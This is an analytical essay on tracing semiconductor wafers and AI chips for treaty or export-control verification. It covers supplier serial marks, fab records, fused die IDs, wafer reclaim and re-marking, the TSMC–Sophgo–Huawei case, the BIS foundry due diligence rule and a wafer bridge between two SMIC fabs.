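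Critical Manufacturing says that checking slots can be more reliable and cheaper than verifying wafers' physical IDs at each step. The process in the TSMC patent, in which tools read the back of the wafer at every layer, is therefore among the more thorough ones that fabs might use. In a fab that reads the marks less often, a wafer could go through dozens of tools between readings.

This is usually good enough for production, since a missing or extra wafer changes the slot map, but it doesn't detect a substitution. If someone removes K7Q20431WAB5 from slot 7 and puts an undeclared wafer in its place, the tool still finds 25 wafers in 25 slots, and the MES keeps adding steps to the removed wafer's history. Only reading the mark would expose the swap, and even that would fail if the new wafer had a cloned serial.

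An inspector would therefore want to know, for each entry in a wafer's history, whether a reader produced the ID or the system inferred it from the slot. Fifty entries that all derive from one reading at the wafer start provide little more evidence than that reading alone.

### Honest mix-ups and missing wafers

Wafers also end up in the wrong place by accident. Bailey and Clark describe tools that "compress" a box by moving its wafers into adjacent slots, and others that reverse the order, so that the wafer from slot 1 returns to slot 25. A furnace may process 200 wafers together and put some back in the wrong boxes. A lithography machine that can't align the last wafer or two of a lot may hold them and release them with a different lot. Bailey and Clark estimated that catching such mix-ups would save a fab two to four lots a month, but they were selling a way to catch them and writing about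 fabs less automated than today's.

The electronic record can be weakest where such mix-ups are most likely. A SEMI form proposing changes to E90 quotes a comment in the standard that no events are reported during part of the assembly of a wafer batch. If the tool sends the host no message when it moves a wafer into a batch, the host must infer the wafer's new position from the plan.

An inspector who finds the wrong wafer in slot 7 can't assume that anyone is cheating. But a fab that had secretly swapped wafers could blame the furnace, and its records would probably contain enough real accidents to make this believable. Inspectors would learn more from the pattern across many cases than from any single one. When wafers are mixed up by accident, each one missing from its place should turn up as an extra wafer somewhere else, and a sorter should find it within days.

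SEMI's *Line Item Revision to E90-1224*, a proposal approved for work in June 2026, reproduces E90's definitions of how a wafer's processing can end: processed, rejected, skipped, stopped, aborted or lost. "Lost" covers both a wafer that has broken inside the tool and one that somebody has taken out of it. This causes another difficulty for a treaty account, because a broken wafer is scrap but a removed one may have been diverted. To tell which happened, an inspector would need to see the fragments or find the wafer's next appearance in the records.

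The proposal also points out that a wafer stays "in process" the whole time it moves through several chambers in a tool, so the host can't tell how far it got if something fails. SEMI's task force wants to add more detailed states and a separate state for wafers that engineers have reworked by hand. Both changes would help an inspector reconstruct what happened to a wafer, although the task force proposed them to help fabs recover from faults.

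### From the wafer to the chip

Cutting the wafer into dies separates them from the front mark, which lies in the unused ring at the wafer's edge. After that, a chip's link to its wafer depends on a die ID. Cankaya's *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* describes the usual form, the electronic chip ID (ECID). During wafer test, before the wafer is cut, a tester writes a number into each die by blowing microscopic fuses. The number typically encodes the lot, the wafer and the die's position on the wafer.

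With a lot number like P4M218, such an identifier would take only 45 fuses on a chip with tens of billions of transistors. The lot number's six letters or digits allow about 2.2 billion combinations, which take 32 fuses. Another five can hold a wafer number from 1 to 25, and eight can hold the die's row and column on a wafer with about 65 large dies.

An inspector reads the number by connecting an adapter to the test pins on the circuit board, and the chip can stay in its package. Changing the number is much harder, because a blown fuse can't be restored electrically and a forger can only blow more of them. If a blown fuse stands for 1, wafer 7 is 00111 in binary. Blowing one more fuse can turn it into 15 or 23, but 6 and 8 are impossible because each would require restoring a blown fuse. To write an arbitrary number, a forger would have to open the package and rebuild the circuit with a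 focused ion beam, as Cankaya notes, which is slow and leaves traces.

The fuses protect the number after the tester has written it, but they don't ensure that it was correct to begin with. The tester can identify which die it is touching, but it has to get the lot and wafer number from a mark, a slot or the production database. If the fab starts an undeclared wafer and gives it an invented lot number, the fuses will permanently store the false number. If it reuses the number of a declared wafer, the two wafers will produce pairs of chips with identical die IDs. Anyone who read both chips in a pair would have strong evidence of fraud, but the two might be in different countries.

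Die IDs of this kind also don't contain the supplier serial. A treaty could ask chip designers to add it. The eight free characters and the supplier code would need about 51 more fuses, and the tester could leave out the check characters. An inspector could then compare a finished chip directly with the wafer maker's delivery list, without looking up the link in the database. The inspector would still have to trust whoever operates the tester, because the fab or its contractor would be writing the number.

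Two further SEMI standards provide formats for records at this stage. E142 defines the substrate map, a grid that stores data for each position on a wafer, tray or other carrier of chips. PDF Solutions' *SEMI E142* lists data the map can hold, including device IDs, test grades and transfer data, which matters once the dies leave the wafer. Semiconductor Digest's *Mapping and Traceability Minimize Recall Costs* describes a proposal under which a machine that moves dies from a wafer to a strip would report where each one came from. Without that report, a packaging plant knows where a chip sits on the strip but not which wafer it came from or where on that wafer it was.

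SEMI's specification for substrate traceability, T17 (SEMI, 2006), standardises how equipment represents and communicates tracing data about wafers and other substrates. It refers to T7, so it was apparently written with the supplier's mark in mind. SEMI reapproved the 2006 version in 2023. Its scope excludes anything whose main purpose isn't traceability, such as running production. A treaty body could use T17 and E142 to request records from different fabs in the same format, but a fab could still enter false data.

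### The chain of identifiers

Put together, the supplier serial K7Q20431WAB5 leads to the fab wafer ID P4M218, wafer 7, and from there to a die ID such as P4M218, wafer 7, column 5, row 3. The TSMC patent adds the front mark P4M218-07C3 in between. Each link has its own kind of evidence:

| Link | Evidence outside the database | Does it rest only on the fab's database? |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery list to supplier serial | The supplier's records and the mark on the back | No, until backgrinding removes the mark |
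| Supplier serial to fab wafer ID | None, unless the fab also marks its own ID on the wafer | **Yes** |
| Supplier serial to front mark | Both marks on the same wafer, between passivation and backgrinding | **Yes, after backgrinding** |
| Front mark to die ID | Both on the same wafer, between wafer test and cutting | **Yes, after cutting**, unless the die ID repeats the lot and wafer number |
| Die ID to packaged chip | The fuses inside the chip | No |

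The second link is the weakest. At the wafer start, a person or program assigns K7Q20431WAB5 to wafer 7 of lot P4M218, and nothing on the wafer shows the assignment. A dishonest fab could later change the entry so that a declared serial appears to have been assigned to a different lot. It would have to make the same change wherever else the serial is recorded, including in the sorter logs and in any tool that read the mark, but all of those systems are on its premises.

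The third link offers a way around the problem because, for a short time near the end of production, a wafer has the supplier's string on its back and the fab's string on its front. If an inspector photographs both sides of a sample of wafers during this time, later changes to the database can't affect that record of the link. If the fab must predict the front string from the supplier serial before the inspector turns the wafer over, the check also tests the database.

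How much an inspector could see in one visit depends on whether the wafer is tested before or after grinding. If testing comes first, the tested wafer still has its supplier serial, along with the front mark and readable die IDs. In the TSMC patent, the contractor tests the wafer after grinding has removed the supplier serial. The inspector would then need to visit the fab before grinding and the contractor before cutting, and use the front mark to match each wafer across the two visits.

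### Who stores the serial, and who sees it

Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence that a fab stores supplier serials. Their sorter compares the T7 code on each wafer with data from TSMC's MES, so the MES must store the code. The patent, from nearly two decades later, also describes a database that links the supplier's code to the front mark. TSMC therefore very probably stores the serials of its production wafers, or did on at least some lines.

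The evidence for other companies is weaker, partly because "wafer ID" can mean either the supplier's serial or a number added by the fab. Bailey and Clark report that many fabs in the 1990s inscribed a short second number of their own because operators couldn't reliably tell wafers apart by the suppliers' strings of 12 to 18 characters. They argued that automatic readers made the second number unnecessary and that dropping it could free space for up to 1.5 percent more dies. An Axcelis manager gave Curran the example of a reader finding "lot 500 and wafer 12", which could have been such a second number or the result of looking up a supplier serial. AMD's sorters checked every wafer, but it is unclear from the description whose number they read.

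Even without a treaty, fabs have a reason to keep a record of each wafer's serial, because it helps them trace defects. But they may not keep the record long enough for a treaty inspector, who might ask about a wafer years after its chips were sold, when the fab no longer has any commercial use for the record.

Figures for reading failures in production are also hard to find, though the equipment makers plainly expect some. Vision Systems Design's *Cognex wafer reader has double the processing power* describes software that tries the T7 code first and falls back on the readable line if wafer processing has degraded the code too much. Axcelis needed a reader that could cope with the way polishing and copper wiring change a mark's appearance. Neither account gives a failure rate, and Zhang and colleagues' perfect average score came from clean wafers.

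The rate would matter greatly to an inspector. Suppose a fab starts 100,000 wafers a month and reads each one 50 times. If one reading in 1,000 fails permanently, the host has to resolve 5,000 cases a month, and a few dozen false overrides would be hard to spot among them. If one in 100,000 fails, an inspector could look into all 50 cases.

Few people outside the fab see this process. In the patent, the manufacturer keeps the database that links the strings, and the packaging contractor works from the front mark. The contractor needs to know which dies are good but has no obvious need for the supplier serial. The wafer maker knows what it shipped but normally has no reason to learn which lot a wafer joined or what the fab printed on it.

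SEMI has tried to improve the flow of information between companies with its standard T23, which sets minimum requirements for identifying and tracing a device through the supply chain. It is intended for everyone from suppliers of materials to makers of finished systems. SEMI writes on its traceability page that companies' earlier unwillingness to share device information, even to find out why a part had failed, had hindered end-to-end tracing. A fab would probably resist giving its wafer histories to a foreign inspector much more strongly, because they would also reveal its yields and how much it makes for each customer. Cankaya proposes that TSMC publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its die ID records, to make them hard to alter while keeping them confidential.

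## Wafer reclaim: marks removed, replaced and copied in ordinary trade

Many wafers in a fab never become chips. Engineers run monitor wafers through a process step to measure its results, and they use dummy wafers to keep a machine's conditions steady. Afterwards, a reclaim company can strip and polish the used wafers and return them for reuse. This removes silicon from the wafers' surfaces, so it can also remove the supplier's marks, without any intent to cheat.

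RS Technologies Co., Ltd, a Japanese firm, has about a third of the world reclaim market. Sato's (2024) report on the firm estimates that monitor and dummy wafers make up about 20 percent of the wafers entering a production line. About 80 percent of those are reclaimed, and they cost roughly a quarter less than new wafers. On these figures, a line that takes in 100,000 wafers a month takes in about 16,000 reclaimed ones. An inspector who checked these against the wafer makers' latest deliveries would find thousands that were not listed, for innocent reasons.

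Some of them may be wafers that the fab rejected. A 1990s reclaim patent published by the European Patent Office mentions rejects from chip production among the wafers that reclaimers receive. A wafer that the fab's records list as scrapped can therefore come back as a test wafer with the same serial. Wafers that can't be reclaimed may leave the chip industry. Shinryo Corporation's *Technical Information Sheet* says the company sells them for solar cells or as silicon material.

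### Stripping, polishing and thickness

Jensch and Thomson (1998), in *The move to 300-mm wafers*, describe a typical sequence. The reclaimer gives the incoming wafers a log number, sorts them by the films on them and strips the films with chemicals. It then sorts the wafers by thickness so that polishing removes a similar amount from each. After polishing and cleaning the wafers, it measures their thickness, flatness and electrical resistivity, counts the particles on their surfaces and ships them.

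The amount of silicon lost depends on the damage and the customer's requirements. For lightly used wafers, Seiren's *Wafer Reclaim* describes a purely chemical treatment that leaves the thickness unchanged but removes particles less well than polishing. That treatment should leave even a shallow mark in place. SVM's *Polishing & Reclaim* lists treatments from stripping and cleaning through a minimal "kiss" polish to a full repolish.

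Older methods removed a lot of silicon because they damaged the wafer as they cleaned it. Lapping, which rubs the wafer against a metal plate with an abrasive slurry, leaves cracks 10 to 15 micrometres deep, according to the European patent. Polishing then has to remove 15 to 22 micrometres to get below the cracks. The inventors replaced the metal plate with a hard plastic pad, which causes shallower cracks, and reduced the total loss to between 12 and 30 micrometres per cycle.

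Estimates of how many times a wafer can be reclaimed vary widely. The patent gives one to three cycles for the older methods, and SVM says up to five. Wafer World's *Silicon Wafer* (2019) says that wafers survive relatively few cycles because polishing removes tens of micrometres. Sato lists 20 to 30 cycles among the selling points of RS Technologies and calls this about double the industry average.

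Different polishing losses could explain most of the disagreement. If a 300 mm wafer starts 775 micrometres thick and remains usable down to 600, it can lose 175 micrometres. At 30 micrometres a cycle, it lasts five cycles, which is consistent with SVM's figure, while 25 cycles would require a loss of only 7 micrometres each time. UniversityWafer's *Silicon Wafer Reclaiming Services* gives no universal number, because edge damage and contamination can also make a wafer unusable.

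### When the mark disappears

Whether a mark survives depends on how much silicon the reclaimer removes from the marked side. The inventors of the plastic-pad process preferred to polish the opposite side, partly because the mark lets fabs trace the wafer. Many chipmakers kept each wafer's history to avoid carrying contamination from one process to another. The inventors expected marks 20 to 50 micrometres deep to last until the final cycle in most cases.

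That account covers 150 mm and 200 mm wafers with one polished face. Suppliers polish 300 mm wafers on both sides, and a reclaimer that restores both faces also polishes the mark.

Suppose the invented wafer K7Q20431WAB5 leaves its supplier with a mark 50 micrometres deep. In each cycle, stripping and etching remove 5 micrometres of silicon from each face, and polishing removes another 10 from each polished face. These losses are assumed, but both totals fall within the patent's range.

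| | Only the front polished | Both faces polished |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss per cycle | 20 µm | 30 µm |
| Loss from the marked face per cycle | 5 µm | 15 µm |
| A soft mark 3 µm deep | Gone in cycle 1 | Gone in cycle 1 |
| The 50 µm mark | Gone in cycle 10 | Gone in cycle 4 |
| Wafer thickness at that point | 575 µm | 655 µm |

If the fab stops using wafers at a thickness of 600 micrometres, the wafer polished only on the front reaches that limit before it loses its mark. The wafer polished on both sides loses its identifying mark in the fourth cycle but is still thick enough for a fifth.

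### New marks on old wafers

In M38, the industry specification for reclaimed wafers, SEMI (2018) says that the supplier's mark on a 300 mm wafer sometimes has to be re-inscribed after one or more reclaim cycles, and an appendix covers the procedure. SEMI (2023) reapproved this 2012 revision of the standard, which remains in force.

To "re-inscribe" a mark most naturally means to write the same string again, although SEMI's summary doesn't say so explicitly. If the reclaimer repeats K7Q20431WAB5, it legitimately writes another company's supplier code on the wafer, so a fresh mark with a wafer maker's code isn't evidence of forgery. If the reclaimer assigns a new string instead, only its records connect the wafer's earlier history to its later one.

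The vendor GINECHIP advertises this second approach. It says it photographs what is left of the old mark, writes a new ID and keeps a log that links the new ID to the old one and to the reclaim batch. It also offers to remove marks from wafers that a customer wants to repurpose. The company's page is on a web host's default address, so it is weak evidence that the firm does much of this work, but the reclaim trade plausibly needs the service it describes.

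Better-established firms also mark wafers to order. Pure Wafer's *Wafer Reclaim* describes the company as the largest reclaim provider in North America and lists laser marking as an option. The firm can therefore strip a wafer, polish it and give it a new mark.

| Firm | Marks it offers | Depth | Wafer diameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure Wafer's *Laserscribe* | T7, M12, M13 and custom marks | 5–65 µm | 100–300 mm |
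| SVM | Text and bar codes, front or back | 1–100 µm | 50–300 mm |
| GINECHIP | T7, M12 and M13 | 1–50 µm | 100–300 mm |

An outside reclaimer is useful for treaty accounting because it holds a record that the fab does not control. An inspector could use the log number that Jensch and Thomson describe to find out when a batch of wafers arrived and left. The inspector would lose this check if the fab reclaimed its own wafers. Jensch and Thomson considered in-house reclaim in 1998 and thought it uneconomic, but a government trying to keep wafers out of foreign records might accept the cost.

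Some reclaimers already have their own codes on SEMI's supplier list. A treaty could also require them to use those codes on re-marked wafers and to report the old and new strings together. An inspector could then recognise a reclaimed wafer from its mark and look up its earlier serial. The present standard was written for fabs that want clean, traceable test wafers and have little need for a public link between the two strings.

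### How easily a mark can be copied

Nothing in the T7 symbol restricts who can write it. SEMI sells the specification to non-members for $193, and software from Barcodesoft generates both the check characters and the instructions for the marking machine. A firm that accepts a marking order has no common register to check whether the customer is entitled to the string.

The machines are ordinary industrial equipment too. In *Wafer Laser Marking System*, Han's Laser advertises one that takes wafers from a magazine, finds their edges and positions the mark with a camera. In Semiconductor Digest, a product manager at the laser maker MKS describes a marking laser that is 280 by 130 by 85 mm, smaller than a shoebox, and needs no additional cooling. MKS engineers used it to mark silicon carbide, a much harder material than silicon.

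A correct mark alone therefore does not prove where a wafer came from. The string K7Q20431WAB5 could be on the wafer its supplier shipped, on the same wafer after a reclaimer rewrote the mark, or on a different wafer. To tell these cases apart, an inspector needs the wafer's records, a physical examination, or a second reading of the same serial somewhere else.

### Whether reclaimed wafers could become AI chips

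A copied serial helps hide chip production only if the wafer carrying it is good enough to make the chips. Reclaimed wafers have long come close to the quality of new ones in some respects. The process in the plastic-pad patent was meant to produce wafers fit for commercial circuits, and M38 includes a table of requirements for reclaimed wafers used in advanced device production. The generations SEMI lists there, 180 and 130 nanometres, were advanced around 2000 and are far coarser than those used for today's AI processors.

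Reclaimers have improved since then. In 1998 Jensch and Thomson quoted a specification of 50 particles per wafer at a size of 160 nanometres. Pure Wafer now counts defects down to 19 nanometres. It also promises fewer than 10¹⁰ metal atoms per square centimetre, or roughly one for every 70,000 silicon atoms on the surface, and a thickness that varies by less than 1 micrometre across the wafer. These figures are good for a test wafer, but they don't show whether the wafer would suit a leading-edge process, because advanced lithography needs much tighter flatness within each small area it exposes.

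Repeated use makes wafers harder to reclaim. SEMI's *Silicon Reclaim Wafer Market Expected to Grow to $562 Million by 2019* (2018) reported that reclaimers were struggling with complex films, tightening particle limits and poor yields from wafers already reclaimed several times. In M38, SEMI cautions buyers about wafers whose heat treatment, internal contamination or earlier coatings are unknown. A fab that used such a wafer for AI processors would risk months of processing, and possibly its tools, to avoid buying a new blank.

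Copper is a particular problem because chipmakers use it for wiring and it can move into the silicon. *New Process for Reclaiming Test Wafers without Copper Contamination* (Suzuki, Takada and Kawai, 2007) describes a new etchant and polishing slurry meant to keep copper from spreading to the wafer during reclaim, and a way to remove copper that has already penetrated it. According to Sato, RS Technologies can clean such wafers well enough for use in other processes, while wafers cleaned by its competitors have to go back to the copper line.

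Processors made on epitaxial wafers need an extra crystal layer, which is usually only a few micrometres thick. A full repolish would remove that layer, so somebody would have to grow another. M38 sets no requirements for the layer.

The new mark can cause defects. Lin, Chiu and colleagues (2000) report in a TSMC patent, *Simplified process for the fabrication of deep clear laser marks*, that deep marking leaves ridges 3 to 15 micrometres high, which can break off and cause scratches and particles. Even an intact ridge could hold the back of the wafer away from a machine's support and put part of the front out of focus. SVM offers temporary coatings to catch the debris.

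AI chips could still be made on reclaimed wafers, but these problems make them an unattractive choice. A government with its own wafer maker could more easily leave some new wafers off the list than use reclaimed ones. For a treaty, the main effect of reclaim is probably that it adds many legitimate exceptions to the records, and a false entry might go unnoticed among them.

### Traces of reclaim and re-marking

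A reclaimed wafer is thinner than it was when new. In the example with both faces polished, K7Q20431WAB5 would be 745 micrometres thick after one cycle and 685 after three. A 300 mm wafer loses about 1.6 grams for each 10 micrometres removed, so an inspector could use a laboratory balance for a quick first check on blank wafers.

New wafers vary in thickness, which limits what the check can show. The European Patent Office patent lists tolerances of ±15 to ±50 micrometres for the smaller wafers it covers. With a tolerance of ±20 micrometres, a 300 mm wafer measuring 755 micrometres could be new, or it could have started at 775 and been through one light reclaim cycle. The supplier's measurement of that particular wafer would resolve most of this doubt. If the record for K7Q20431WAB5 gives 776 micrometres and the wafer measures 755, either somebody has removed silicon or this is a different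 wafer.

Polishing also makes the dots shallower. In an example from Koo and colleagues, it reduces a mark's depth from 45 to 35 micrometres. Dots with sloping walls also become narrower as polishing lowers the surface around them. A mark that has been through several reclaim cycles should therefore have smaller dots than the supplier made. A rewritten mark may have fresh rims and a different depth.

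One supplier's original marking method is public. *30-mm wafer marking system shipped* (2002) reports that Shin-Etsu bought a machine to hard-mark 300 mm wafers on a pilot line before etching and polishing them. A shallow, freshly melted mark on a wafer from that line would therefore look out of place, though an authorised reclaimer could have made it.

Removing the dots may still leave damage in the crystal. In SUMCO's experiments, strain around many of the dots remained after a shallow etch. A reclaimer that polishes only to the bottom of a mark might therefore leave strained silicon underneath, which an examiner could look for with a strain-imaging instrument. GINECHIP says it uses an atomic force microscope to confirm that mark removal leaves no cracks below the surface, but this type of microscope measures the shape of the surface, so a clean result wouldn't rule out strain deeper down.

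A buried trace of an old mark would still not prove that a wafer had been used before. Koo and colleagues describe a way of making new wafers in which the manufacturer polishes away the first mark and keeps a second. An examiner who found traces of the first mark might mistake a new wafer for a reclaimed one.

Several smaller features could support the other evidence. The effects in the middle column are documented, but their use in an inspection is an inference.

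| Feature | Documented effect | Possible use in an inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Material in the dots | Films deposited during earlier use can stay in the pits, though acid can remove metals such as aluminium | Residue in a supposedly new blank suggests earlier use, but clean dots prove little |
| Square pits on the back | Etching in hot potassium hydroxide leaves pits up to 20 µm wide | On a 300 mm wafer sold with a polished back, they suggest later treatment |
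| Fine grooves around the edge | Cleaning with coarse abrasive tape leaves shallow grooves | They suggest reclaim, but wafer makers also finish edges with tape |
| Copper inside the silicon | Copper can penetrate a test wafer during use | It suggests earlier processing, but some reclaimers can remove it |

The easiest trace to check is in the supplier's records. An invented serial should have no shipping entry, and a copied serial leads to the entry for the original wafer, which might give a dopant, a resistivity and a thickness that the inspected wafer doesn't match. Resistivity often wouldn't distinguish two wafers of the same product, since a supplier makes them to the same specification, but their exact thicknesses could still differ. Suppliers would have to keep those measurements for each serial and give them to someone other than the fab before the inspection.

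## The TSMC chips found in Huawei processors: what production records missed

A fab can record every wafer correctly and still be wrong about who the chips are for. In 2023 and 2024 TSMC made AI dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Dies of the same design apparently ended up in processors sold by Huawei, which US export rules barred TSMC from supplying. Published accounts of the case mention no missing wafers or false marks.

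### From a teardown to an investigation

Huawei is on the US Entity List, so companies need a licence to supply it with US technology. The restriction covers TSMC's factories in Taiwan because their equipment contains US technology. TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020. TSMC also needs a licence to make certain advanced chips for any customer in China.

In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that studies chips by taking them apart, found a TSMC die inside Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor. According to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025), TSMC then suspended shipments to its customer Sophgo. Anonymous sources said the chip TSMC made for Sophgo matched the one in the Huawei processor. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. TSMC says in its 2024 annual report that it notified US and Taiwanese authorities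 in October about one type of chip it made for a customer.

In November 2024 the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping chips to China if they were made on a 7-nanometre or finer process and could be used for AI. It added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025. The listing was an administrative decision, not a court's finding that Sophgo had passed chips to Huawei.

By April 2025 the department was investigating TSMC's work for Sophgo. Sources told Reuters that the penalty could be $1 billion or more. The law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions, but the department can settle for much less. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million over sales of more than $1.1 billion to Huawei. The department normally starts a case by sending the company a proposed charging letter, and it had taken no public action against TSMC by then.

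In an August 2026 letter to the department, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China (2026), still described the $1 billion penalty as "potential", so the case was apparently unresolved almost two years after the teardown. Moolenaar states as fact that Sophgo was a front company for Huawei. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the think tank CSIS, more carefully says that Huawei "allegedly" obtained the chips through front companies. TechInsights did find the die, but how it reached Huawei remains a matter of allegation. Sophgo's denial is nevertheless hard to reconcile with the reported match.

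### How many wafers

The public figures come from outsiders, some of whom counted dies and others wafers or dollars. The table converts them to wafers by assuming 65 to 90 dies per wafer, which is about right for dies of 800 to 600 square millimetres. Allowing for defective dies would raise the number of wafers.

| Source | Estimate | Approximate number of wafers |
|---|---|---|
| Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala | Thousands of wafers | Thousands |
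| CSIS | More than 2 million chips | 22,000–31,000 |
| Lennart Heim of RAND, in Claims Journal | Nearly 3 million chips | 33,000–46,000 |
| House Select Committee on China | About $500 million of wafers | 33,000–50,000, if each cost $10,000–15,000 |

The lowest figure is from Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, a report that the research firm SemiAnalysis published in the month of the teardown. They wrote that Huawei had used other Chinese design firms as well as Sophgo. The later estimates all imply tens of thousands of wafers, but they may not be independent. Moolenaar took the $500 million from a later SemiAnalysis article, and doubling it gives exactly the $1 billion that the sources had mentioned as a possible fine.

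Even 50,000 wafers would be only half a month's starts for a fab that starts 100,000 a month. Spread over two years, they would not stand out in TSMC's totals.

TSMC can search its manufacturing execution system (MES) for every lot printed with the design in question and count, rather than estimate, the wafers it started, scrapped and finished. Its invoices show how many it sold. Investigators could compare TSMC's counts with an outside count from the packaging contractor's receipts.

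Investigators could use supplier serials to check whether TSMC's list of lots was complete. They would take the wafer makers' delivery lists for 2023 and 2024 and check what happened to each wafer. If the records showed no product for a group of serials, or an unusual number of wafers scrapped, some of those wafers might belong to lots missing from the list. Investigators would have to compare documents, because backgrinding would already have removed the marks.

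Die IDs, if the dies have them, could help trace a finished processor back to an order. The reported match was between designs, which identifies the type of die but not the order it came from. If Huawei did buy through several firms, an ID read from the die inside the processor could lead to a particular lot, and from there to the customer who paid for it.

### What the customer's name leaves out

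Suppose the invented wafer K7Q20431WAB5 had been one of those TSMC made for Sophgo. A wafer register would show when the supplier delivered it, when the fab started it in lot P4M218, which design it received and where it went for packaging. An inspector who turned the wafer over before backgrinding would find the right serial. The customer's name in the register would be correct too, since Sophgo placed the order. But a serial number can't show whether Sophgo was buying for itself or someone else.

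TSMC similarly said in its annual report that its place in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" into who uses its chips (quoted in Taipei Times, 2025). TSMC was under investigation, so it had an interest in saying this. Heim argued that even with limited visibility, TSMC had reason to refuse the order because the design was for AI and the customer was based in China.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the export controls, thinks it can be difficult for a fab to tell what kind of chip it is making. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that a contract may prevent the fab from analysing the customer's design file, and that the file may not reveal the chip's performance even if the fab can read it. Earlier guidance told fabs to be suspicious of products with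 more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. A customer could stay just below that transistor count and have a packaging company build the die into a more powerful product.

How much a false customer matters under a treaty depends on what the treaty limits. If it caps the number of AI chips a country's fabs produce, the Sophgo dies count towards TSMC's total whoever receives them, provided the fab has classified the design correctly. If it limits how many chips each country can buy, the account would still be correct in this case, because Sophgo and Huawei are both Chinese, but it would be wrong if the buyer were a front company in a third country. A ban on supplying particular companies is the easiest limit to evade with a false customer, and TSMC had to apply such a ban to Huawei.

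### The foundry due diligence rule

BIS responded on 16 January 2025 by publishing the foundry due diligence rule, and required companies to comply from the end of that month. The rule presumes that any logic chip made on a process of 16/14 nanometres or finer is a restricted AI chip, so the foundry (a fab that makes chips to other companies' designs) needs a licence to export it anywhere in the world.

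A fab can avoid the licence requirement by working for a designer that BIS has approved. The first list had 33, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple. A fab can also work for an "authorized" designer, which must be headquartered in Taiwan or certain other countries, have no ultimate parent in China, and agree to supply information for the fab's reports. Otherwise, an approved packaging company, or the fab itself if it does the packaging, can attest that the finished product's transistor count is below a limit. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, written with a former TSMC lawyer, puts that limit at around 30 to 40 billion, depending on the memory and the year.

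BIS wanted checkable criteria. A fab knows which process it used, and it can ask the packaging company for the transistor count. For authorized designers, the fab also has to fill in a vetting form about the customer. Warning signs on the form include a freight forwarder named as the final destination and a buyer who seems to be paying too much.

The rule's reporting section requires very little production data. *Reporting requirements for “front-end fabricators”* (BIS, 2025) makes fabs report each quarter the name of each authorized designer that buys restricted chips from them, the product names and the number of chips sold. It does not require wafer counts, lot numbers, supplier serials or die IDs. Fabs need not report sales to approved designers, including Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, so the reports can't be added up to find how many such chips a fab has made.

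Even a wafer count would make the reports easier to check. Suppose a fab reports selling 40,000 chips of one product. BIS can't tell from that figure alone whether any dies are unaccounted for. If it also knew that the fab had finished 1,000 wafers of that design with 65 dies on each, it could ask what happened to the other 25,000 dies. Most might be defective or still in stock.

For much of 2025 and 2026 it was unclear whether all of the foundry rule still applied. Its worldwide licence requirement had first appeared in the AI Diffusion Rule, and BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) in July warned that a loophole remained open. In August, Moolenaar asked BIS to confirm that the foundry rule was in effect, although he believed that TSMC and other foundries had been following it. BIS had continued to administer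 parts of the rule, and in April BIS (2026) extended the deadline by which designers must apply for approval to 31 December 2026.

A new interim rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule but keeps the presumption about advanced chips. It also narrows the ways fabs and packaging companies can overcome that presumption when the designer is neither approved nor authorized. The law firm's list of main changes includes nothing on wafer records.

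TSMC could previously examine the computing power of some Chinese designs and conclude that they needed no licence. *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that it can no longer do so for the affected customers. Two people familiar with the matter said that TSMC had halted affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtained a US licence. Its guidance also called for closer checks on customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes, including for orders placed through subsidiaries abroad. A front company would find these checks harder to pass than TSMC's earlier ones, but they depend on ownership records and shipping papers, which a fab can't verify by inspecting its wafers.

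### Two SMIC buildings joined by a bridge

The dies made for Sophgo left the fab before anything visibly went wrong. At SMIC, a Chinese contract chipmaker, it is hard to tell where one fab ends and the next begins. Patel and colleagues reported in 2024 that two SMIC fabs were connected by a wafer bridge, an automated overhead track that carries wafers between them. One fab worked on advanced chips and was on the Entity List. The other was not, and could import more foreign equipment because it was supposed to run only older processes.

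The three analysts considered the buildings effectively one fab. They cited the bridge as a reason to suspect that the advanced production line was using equipment imported for its neighbour. The suspicion is reasonable, but the bridge alone does not prove it.

Separate accounts for each building could miss such sharing. Suppose the listed building starts 10,000 AI wafers a month and the other starts 20,000 wafers of older chips. If all the AI wafers cross the bridge for an etching step and then return, each building still finishes as many wafers as it started, so the two balances don't show that the second building helped make AI chips.

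SMIC could also use the bridge to understate its AI production. It could start 2,000 more AI wafers in the unlisted building, send them across for the most demanding steps and bring them back to finish. SMIC would still report 10,000 starts for the listed building, although the machines there had processed 12,000 AI wafers. It would record the extra 2,000 as older chips in the unlisted building's account.

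A machine on the track that recorded every wafer's supplier serial, with the time and direction of travel, could show whether the wafers coming back were the ones that had left. A counter would show only the amount of traffic. If K7Q20431WAB5 started in the unlisted building as a wafer of simple display chips and then made ten trips to the advanced one, an inspector would have good reason to examine it. The readings could also expose a cloned serial, because the same number might cross twice in one direction without returning in between.

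One sorter could handle the workload. If 12,000 wafers a month each made ten return trips, it would have to read 240,000 marks, which would take about 240 hours at the speed Bailey and Clark reported. The inspectors would need to control the sorter or at least receive its readings directly, since SMIC could otherwise edit the log along with its other records.

The readings would show where a wafer went, but inspectors would need the records of individual tools to learn what happened to it there. The readings would also miss wafers that staff moved through another door, for example in a box on a cart. Patel and colleagues describe other unlisted Chinese fabs built next to listed ones or across the street from them, and warn that equipment delivered to a warehouse can later go to any fab. They argue that export controls should treat fabs in China as interchangeable.

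The simplest way to account for wafers would be to treat the two SMIC buildings as one site and count wafers as they enter and leave it. Readings at the bridge would still be useful if a treaty allowed AI chips in one building and banned them in the other.

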